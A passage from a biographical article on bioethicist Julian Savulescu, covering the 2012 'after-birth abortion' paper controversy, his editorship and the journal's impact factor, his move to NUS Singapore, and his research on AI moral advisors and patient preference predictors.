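Giubilini and Minerva inferred that no harm occurs if no one is harmed. Savulescu had a reason to resist this part of their argument, because his own principle of procreative beneficence relies on the idea of impersonal harm.

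The paper's online publication date is uncertain. Savulescu later gave it as January 2012, but BioEdge's *The latest goss on infanticide* gives 23 February. The February date fits the timing of the reaction better, since Savulescu first defended the paper publicly on 28 February.

News of the paper spread soon after BioEdge covered it, according to The Ethics Blog's *How should one respond when ethicists publish arguments in favor of infanticide?* (2012). The Blaze, the website of the American conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, also covered it, and some of its readers called for the authors' deaths. Giubilini and Minerva received death threats, and the journal received abusive emails. The New Statesman noted both horror and some glee among anti-abortion campaigners, many of whom had long said that abortion and infanticide were morally the same and now had two philosophers agreeing with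 them.

In an open letter quoted by BioEdge, Giubilini and Minerva apologised for the offence. They said they had not proposed legalising infanticide and had meant the paper as "a pure exercise of logic" for other academics. But in the paper they had claimed to show that their premises were true, which goes further than working out what follows from them.

### Savulescu's defence and his critics

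Savulescu first defended publishing Giubilini and Minerva's paper in *Liberals Are Disgusting* (2012), a BMJ blog post titled after a comment on The Blaze. He wrote that the paper's arguments were largely not new, because Tooley, Singer and Harris had already defended infanticide. Giubilini and Minerva's contribution was to apply the arguments to the interests of mothers and families. In his view, the JME existed to publish well-reasoned argument from widely accepted premises, whatever the conclusion, and would also publish a good paper arguing that abortion should be a crime again. He found the threats disturbing, but not the paper. The copy on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog drew 207 comments, and Harris wrote a separate reply to clarify his position on infanticide.

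Boyd, not Savulescu, had decided to publish the paper. In *Handling Editor Defends Decision*, Boyd explained that he disagreed with the paper's conclusions but thought it good enough to publish after reviewers had criticised it and the authors had revised it. Unlike his fellow editors, he had never met the authors, so he had no conflict of interest. He said he was sorry if the paper had offended people whose own lives might have ended in "after-birth abortion", and he invited them to reply in the journal.

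In March, Savulescu gave a calmer account in Practical Ethics, *Why Did the Journal Publish an Article Defending Infanticide?* (2012). He wrote that he personally opposed legalising infanticide and disagreed with extending the case for it to social reasons. He added that three reviewers had examined the paper and that the JME had published at least 100 articles on infanticide, many of them against it.

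Savulescu was right that the basic argument was old, and even unfriendly readers accepted this. Catholic Moral Theology's *More Ethicists Come Out in Support of Infanticide* called the thesis "not new", though it added that few people currently supported it. But much of the earlier debate concerned severely ill or disabled newborns, and Savulescu himself described the extension to social reasons as relatively novel. That extension was also the part of the paper most likely to shock people, and to defend it he had to rely on the quality of the reasoning rather than on precedent.

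The Guardian column *Infanticide is repellent. Feeling that way doesn't make you Glenn Beck* disputes the starting premise of Giubilini and Minerva's argument. The columnist observes that most people who support legal abortion emphatically deny that it is equivalent to infanticide. They think an embryo is not a human being, a newborn is, and a fetus's moral status changes during pregnancy. If so, most of them do not accept the premise. The columnist also complains that Giubilini and Minerva never considered sex selection, although their argument seems to allow parents to kill a healthy girl because they wanted a boy.

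The objection about premises weakens Savulescu's first defence more than his second. In March he said only that the journal would reject a paper based on "clearly and obviously mistaken premises". Philosophers have disagreed about the moral status of newborns for decades, so this paper could pass that test even if most readers rejected its premises. It is fair to criticise the paper for not discussing sex selection, and reviewers could have asked for that discussion, but journals often publish arguments with gaps that others can criticise.

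Index on Censorship treated the dispute as a test of John Stuart Mill's view that society benefits from hearing dissenting and provocative opinions. The Guardian columnist did not dispute the right to publish, writing that academics should be free "to entertain monstrous ideas" and everyone else free to find them repellent. The columnist was angrier about Savulescu's response. Savulescu had said that academic freedom was under threat from "fanatics opposed to the very values of a liberal society", which was a reasonable description of the people who made death threats. The decision to publish seems defensible, but his first explanation of it was clumsy and said too little about the many others who were disgusted but had threatened nobody.

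### The 2013 double issue

The paper appeared in print in May 2013, in a double issue with 31 other articles on abortion and infanticide. Singer, Tooley and Jeff McMahan contributed, as did John Finnis, a Catholic legal philosopher who opposes both practices. Some contributors, including one who called her article "a pro-choice response", supported abortion but denied that the case for it extends to infanticide.

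In his 2013 editorial *Abortion, infanticide and allowing babies to die, 40 years on*, Savulescu said he was "strongly opposed" to legalising infanticide along the lines that Giubilini and Minerva discussed, but he thought doctors had reason to examine the subject. Under the Groningen Protocol, Dutch doctors may end the life of a newborn who is suffering unbearably and without hope, if the parents ask. Elsewhere, doctors in intensive care sometimes withdraw a baby's ventilator, knowing that the baby will die. Savulescu pointed out that if a parent did the same, people would regard it as homicide. His opposition to legalisation therefore does not show what he thinks of ending a newborn's life to relieve severe suffering.

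The double issue gave the paper's opponents a full hearing but did not satisfy all of them. The Christian Medical Fellowship's *Several leading bioethicists defend the practice of infanticide this week* mentioned only the defenders in its headline, although it acknowledged that contributors disagreed sharply and that some thought even suggesting infanticide disgraced academic work.

### Titles, commentaries and the media

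The scale of the coverage surprised Savulescu. He told Symons that philosophers had discussed the arguments for more than 30 years and that only the audience was new. A month earlier, an article by Frank Miller and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong on what makes killing wrong had caused a smaller controversy in the United States, with calls for at least one of them to be fired. Savulescu concluded that ethicists must now expect that anyone might read a title or a single sentence out of context.

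He concluded from this that before publishing a provocative paper, editors should be sure that they can defend it, that its title is not offensive or needlessly inflammatory, and that nobody can easily quote a line out of context to misrepresent the argument. "After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?" would probably fail the second test. By 2015 the JME also tried to publish opposing commentaries alongside such papers, whereas in 2012 most of the replies had come later.

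At the Murdoch Institute, Savulescu had learned to treat interviews as part of his job. He now thought that media coverage could do more harm than good, because it mostly attracted people who violently disagreed. He still did not shy away from controversial conclusions. In 2012 he said, in remarks quoted in Cook's *The infanticide controversy*, that he did not court notoriety but saw it as part of his job to present arguments neglected in public debate.

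### The journal's impact factor

Savulescu left in 2018, and John McMillan of the University of Otago succeeded him. In their farewell editorial, *Philosophical medical ethics*, Savulescu, Douglas and Wilkinson (2018) wrote that new technologies such as brain organoids and gene editing of embryos had become much more prominent during their seven years as editors. They also said they were proud of the range of views they had published.

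Savulescu also claims in his curriculum vitae that he achieved the highest impact factor in the journal's history. An impact factor is the average number of citations in a given year to the articles a journal published in the previous two years, so it lags behind a change of editor. The Journal of Medical Ethics printed a figure of 1.345 in 2010, under Harris and Holm. The figure of 1.363 it printed in August 2012 still reflected articles from before Savulescu's return.

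The 2019 impact factor is a better measure of his second term, because it counts citations to articles from 2017 and 2018. Researcher.Life's *Aims and Scope of Journal of Medical Ethics* lists it as 2.021, nearly 50% higher than the 2012 figure, and ranks the journal fourth of 16 in medical ethics. The factor rose further under McMillan, to 2.916 in 2020, when the journal ranked third, and to 4.2 in 2023, when it ranked second.

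Savulescu's claim about the record may have been true when he left. For it still to be true in his 2025 curriculum vitae, the journal's impact factor would have had to exceed 4.2 at some point in his editorship, which is very unlikely given the figures before and after his second term. His Uehiro Oxford Institute biography also calls the JME the highest-impact journal in the field. The journal ranked first by impact factor when he handed over in 2004, and first in bioethics on Google Scholar in 2015, but it no longer ranked first by impact factor in 2019.

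## Singapore, continuing Oxford ties and honours, 2022 to 2026

### The move to Singapore

In August 2022 Savulescu joined the National University of Singapore (NUS) as director of its Centre for Biomedical Ethics, with a chair in medical ethics named after Chen Su Lan. NUS Medicine's *Renowned ethicist to head NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics* (2022) gives 28 August as the start of an initial three-year term.

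The centre belongs to the university's medical school, which set it up in September 2006 with a gift from the Chen Su Lan Trust. Asian Bioethics Review's *Centre for Biomedical Ethics* names Alastair Campbell, also the founding editor of the JME, as the centre's founding director. Much of the centre's work is teaching. According to the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *Michael Dunn*, its five-year course in ethics, law and professionalism has nearly 3,000 medical, dental, pharmacy and nursing students at any one time. Its staff also train members of hospital ethics committees and do research to inform health policy.

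In the announcement, Savulescu said he hoped to make the centre "the leading centre in Asia and thus in the world", and to teach people to identify ethical issues and think about them for themselves. He did not say why he wanted to move to Singapore. Explaining what the university wanted from him, the dean of medicine, Chong Yap Seng, said that genomics, big data and artificial intelligence could greatly improve people's health, but only if ethics kept up with them.

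Savulescu's title has since changed from director to head of the centre, probably when his first term ended in August 2025. He was still director in June 2025, when NUS Medicine (2025) announced that his collaborator Brian Earp would become a co-editor of the JME. His curriculum vitae of September 2025 lists him as head. By late November 2026, NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *People* listed him as Head and Sumytra Menon, a lawyer who studies end-of-life decisions, as Director.

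Several people from his earlier career now hold posts at the centre. Earp moved there from Oxford, Peter Singer is a professor of medical ethics, and Dominic Wilkinson is a visiting professor. John McMillan, who took over the JME from Savulescu in 2018, joined in November 2026.

### One day a week at Oxford

In 2022 Savulescu gave up the directorship of Oxford's Uehiro Centre but kept the Uehiro Chair, which his curriculum vitae lists at 20 per cent of full time from August that year. He is often said to have left Oxford then. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, first described him as having been a professor there "until recently", but added a correction after Chris Timpson, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out that Savulescu was staying on with reduced hours.

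The mistake remains on some official pages. SingHealth Academy's *Prof Julian Savulescu* gives his years in the chair as 2002 to 2022, and his own centre's biography, NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *Julian Savulescu*, says he held it "before moving to NUS". Oxford's records are better evidence of who holds an Oxford chair, and University of Oxford's *Academy of Medical Sciences elects five Oxford researchers as new Fellows* (2026) still listed him as holding it in May 2026.

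Savulescu uses his two posts to connect Oxford and NUS. In 2024 the universities set up the Oxford-NUS Centre for Neuroethics and Society, which is part of psychiatry at Oxford and is led by Earp from Singapore. Savulescu and Roger Crisp, his successor at the Uehiro Centre, co-supervise at least one doctoral student in Singapore.

### The Uehiro Oxford Institute

In February 2024 Tetsuji Uehiro, chairman of the Uehiro Foundation, and Irene Tracey, Oxford's vice-chancellor, signed an agreement in Tokyo to endow the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The institute replaced the Uehiro Centre on 1 October that year, with Crisp as its director. Because the gift is an endowment, the institute, unlike the Centre, does not depend on the foundation renewing its support. The gift also pays for research fellowships, senior posts and graduate scholarships. Oxford did not give the amount in its announcement, *Oxford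 University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024).

The Centre had been part of the Faculty of Philosophy, but the institute reports directly to the Humanities Division, the level above. Crisp explained in the Centre's *Annual Report 2023-24* that the institute would be large enough to stand outside any faculty. It also plans to employ specialists from other disciplines and advise outside organisations on ethical problems. One of its early products, a free online tool launched in March 2026, takes museum trustees through the arguments for and against returning a cultural object.

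Savulescu claims in his curriculum vitae to have been "responsible for attracting" the donation. Crisp gives a slightly different account in the Uehiro Oxford Institute report for 2024-25, crediting Savulescu with persuading the foundation to pay for the original Centre and saying the Centre's success led to the endowment. The accounts are compatible, since Savulescu ran the Centre for nearly all of its existence and may have begun the talks. But the foundation signed the agreement about 18 months after Crisp took over, so it seems fairer to say that Savulescu built the relationship and others helped complete the gift. Savulescu spoke at the launch.

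### ANTITHESES

Savulescu's largest current project at Oxford is ANTITHESES, a research programme on deep disagreements about values in medicine and science. Wellcome is funding it with £5,548,400. The Ethox Centre leads the programme under its director, Michael Parker, working with partners in Africa and South East Asia and with the London arts charity Culture&. Parker complained that existing research in ethics was "overly safe and conservative, and overwhelmingly Western", and tended to avoid some problems as unworthy or too difficult.

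The programme's methods are unusual for philosophers. At the launch, participants used palaver, an African form of dispute resolution, to discuss gender and participation in sport. In May 2025 a group including Savulescu released *Last Haven*, a game-like research project in which players weigh the habitats of endangered species against benefits to people. Wilkinson connects the programme with the idea of dissensus from his book with Savulescu.

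Sources differ on Savulescu's role and dates. He calls himself a co-principal investigator for 2025 to 2030. Oxford's 2023-24 report lists him as the principal investigator for NUS, while the next year's report calls him the principal investigator without mentioning NUS. He most likely leads the Singapore part of a programme that Parker leads overall. The award was made before 2025. The Museums Association's *Culture& secures funding for research project* (2023) reported the charity's £500,000 share in May 2023, and work was under way within a year.

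### Committees, grants and publications

Savulescu joined four national committees in Singapore in 2022. Two of them, the Bioethics Advisory Committee and the National Medical Ethics Committee, deal with research and medical practice. A third aims to improve ethical skills in health care, and the fourth handles access to health data through a national platform called TRUST. He also lists work for the health ministry on human genome editing, on big data and AI, and on Singapore's law on biomedical research. These bodies give advice as groups, so it is difficult to say how much of any recommendation is his.

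At the university, he and Wilkinson started a programme in the ethics of treating children. It began in May 2023 with a workshop for 40 people, mostly intensive care staff, on what to do when parents and doctors disagree. Savulescu and Wilkinson had argued over this problem in the case of Charlie Gard. They also ran seminars on real cases in the university hospital's intensive care unit.

According to his curriculum vitae, his current grants total over S$7.7 million, plus more than £13 million on which he is a co-investigator or host. Other people therefore control much of the second sum. One Australian grant funds work on the subject of his doctoral thesis. It pays for an analysis of the main concepts in Australia's debate about voluntary assisted dying, including how to treat doctors who refuse to take part.

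Savulescu shared another grant, of $200,000, with the geneticists Peter Visscher and Loic Yengo and the bioethicist Chris Gyngell. It came from a fund backed by the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn and was for modelling the effects of letting parents select or edit embryos for traits that depend on many genes. The four published *Heritable polygenic editing* in *Nature* in January 2025. They calculated that changing a fairly small number of genetic variants could, in theory, greatly reduce a person's risk of diseases such as coronary artery disease and Alzheimer's. Nobody can yet do this safely. A variant that protects against one disease may also raise the risk of another, and health inequalities would grow if only the rich could afford editing.

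In 2001 Savulescu argued that society should permit genetic selection even if it maintained or increased inequality. By 2025 he and his co-authors treated inequality as a serious ethical problem and argued that decisions about gene editing should consider its effects on everyone. His emphasis had changed, though he may not have changed his mind about what parents should be free to do.

Savulescu and Wilkinson edited *Pandemic Ethics* (2023), a collection on the lessons of COVID-19. In 2026 he wrote with Sinead Prince and others about who counts as a child's parent when an IVF clinic transfers the wrong embryo. With Menon and the geneticist Saumya Jamuar, he wrote in *The Straits Times* about Singapore's plans to protect genetic information, which would still let insurers use diagnoses and family history. The three asked for more transparency and independent guidance on how insurers assess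 such risks.

### Artificial intelligence

Savulescu's work on AI grew out of his work on moral enhancement. In 2015 he and Hannah Maslen imagined a program that would monitor conditions known to distort its users' moral judgement, warn them about their biases and advise them on what to do. One objection to moral enhancement by drugs is that people disagree about what counts as moral improvement. Savulescu and Maslen thought the program would avoid this objection because it would start from each user's own values.

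Savulescu developed the idea of an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018 with Alberto Giubilini, whose paper on infanticide he had defended six years earlier. They based it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer. Firth suggested that an act is right if someone fully informed, impartial, dispassionate and consistent would approve of it. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would also be impartial and consistent, but it would work from the user's principles. They argued that it would increase people's moral autonomy by helping them act on values they already held.

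This makes the adviser less threatening than compulsory drugs, but also less useful for the problem Savulescu and Ingmar Persson had described. If a voter cares little about people in the distant future, an adviser built on her values will also give their interests little weight. Such an adviser could help most where people fail to live up to their own principles.

After language models became widely available, Savulescu began working on models that imitate a particular person. In 2023 he, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Earp and two others published AUTOGEN, for which they trained versions of GPT-3 on the published papers of three of them, including Savulescu. They reported that many of the results were better than the ordinary model's in style and in new ideas, although quality varied more. Another paper that year argued that people who use such tools deserve less credit for good work than they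 would otherwise get, but still deserve blame for bad work.

A more ambitious proposal concerns patients who can no longer make decisions. Usually a relative acts as surrogate and tries to choose as the patient would have. Relatives often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler had suggested surveying large numbers of people about the treatments they would want, then predicting an individual's wishes from facts such as age and sex. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would ignore the patient's own values.

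Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Savulescu, Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised predictor, or P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would further train a language model on material by or about one patient, such as emails, health records, interviews and questionnaires. Ideally, the patient would have chosen the material while she still could. Doctors and relatives would then use the model to predict which treatment she would want, and consider the prediction along with everything else they knew.

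Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected to the proposal because they believed that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, which someone who has known her for years may do but a language model does not. They also feared that the model would default to the most common views in its original training data.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied at length to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They argued that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows why. If close relatives really did grasp patients' reasons, they would presumably be better at predicting patients' choices. A P4 could also point to evidence for people to assess, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate.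 They regard the risk that a P4 will fall back on common views as a technical problem that better training may solve.

They had not yet completed and tested a P4 of their own, but Starke and Jox had helped to build a similar system using different methods. It predicted preferences correctly up to 70.6 per cent of the time, which is at least as accurate as relatives are typically estimated to be. Other critics remain unconvinced, and *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) proposes a different AI predictor.

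The reply makes a good case that a P4 could be useful. It is less convincing about reasons, because a language model's explanation of its prediction may not match what produced it. A relative would have to find the email and decide how much it mattered.

Savulescu's thesis suggests another difficulty. He held there that a person's wishes about an illness are rational only if she has vividly imagined living with it. Researchers plan to test predictors by comparing their predictions with healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses. A model could match those answers perfectly and still repeat all the mistakes that worried Savulescu in 1994.

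### Honours

Savulescu's first major honour after moving to Oxford came in 2005, when the Australian Society for Medical Research made him its National Lecturer and Gold Medallist, an award for leading figures in health research. In 2009 Monash gave him a Distinguished Alumni Award, and *The Weekend Australian* named him the winner of the "thinkers" category in its emerging leaders awards. The University of Bucharest, whose applied ethicists hold an annual workshop with their Oxford colleagues, gave him an honorary doctorate in 2014.

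He lists two prizes for 2019 without naming the winning works. The Daniel M. Wegner prize, for new theory in social and personality psychology, almost certainly went to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), in which Guy Kahane, Jim Everett, Savulescu and others set out the theory behind the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The British Medical Association's President's Choice prize is for a medical book, almost certainly *Ethics, Conflict and Medical Treatment for Children*, which he wrote with Wilkinson.

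The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences elected him a corresponding fellow in 2019, citing his work on the ethics of new biotechnologies and on collective problems such as vaccination and antibiotic resistance. The Australian Academy of the Humanities elected him on 22 November 2023. The UK's Academy of Medical Sciences elected him in May 2026 as one of 60 new fellows. It credits him with anticipating the ethical needs of medical science through his programmes on genetics and neuroscience and the work he did on pandemics before COVID-19. Savulescu called the election a tribute to his colleagues of the previous 25 years.

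### Citations and rankings

In his curriculum vitae, Savulescu reports 38,110 citations on Google Scholar as of September 2025, and an h-index of 96, meaning that 96 of his publications have each been cited at least 96 times. He also reports that ScholarGPS, a Californian company that ranks researchers by their publications and citations, placed him first in the world in bioethics and medical ethics for all time, and fourth in ethics. His first-author papers have a score of 7.4 on SciVal, a research database, compared with an average of 1 for comparable papers.

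These figures show that other researchers use his work a great deal, but they don't measure agreement, since a critic who cites procreative beneficence to reject it also adds to the total. Google Scholar gives every author full credit for a joint paper, and Savulescu often writes in large groups, as with the 2024 paper on the P4, which has twelve authors. The Uehiro Oxford Institute counted 47 journal articles by him in its 2024-25 report, or nearly one a week. Subject rankings depend on how narrowly a company defines each subject. ScholarGPS, for example, also ranks Savulescu third in the world for research on love, out of 13,160 scholars.
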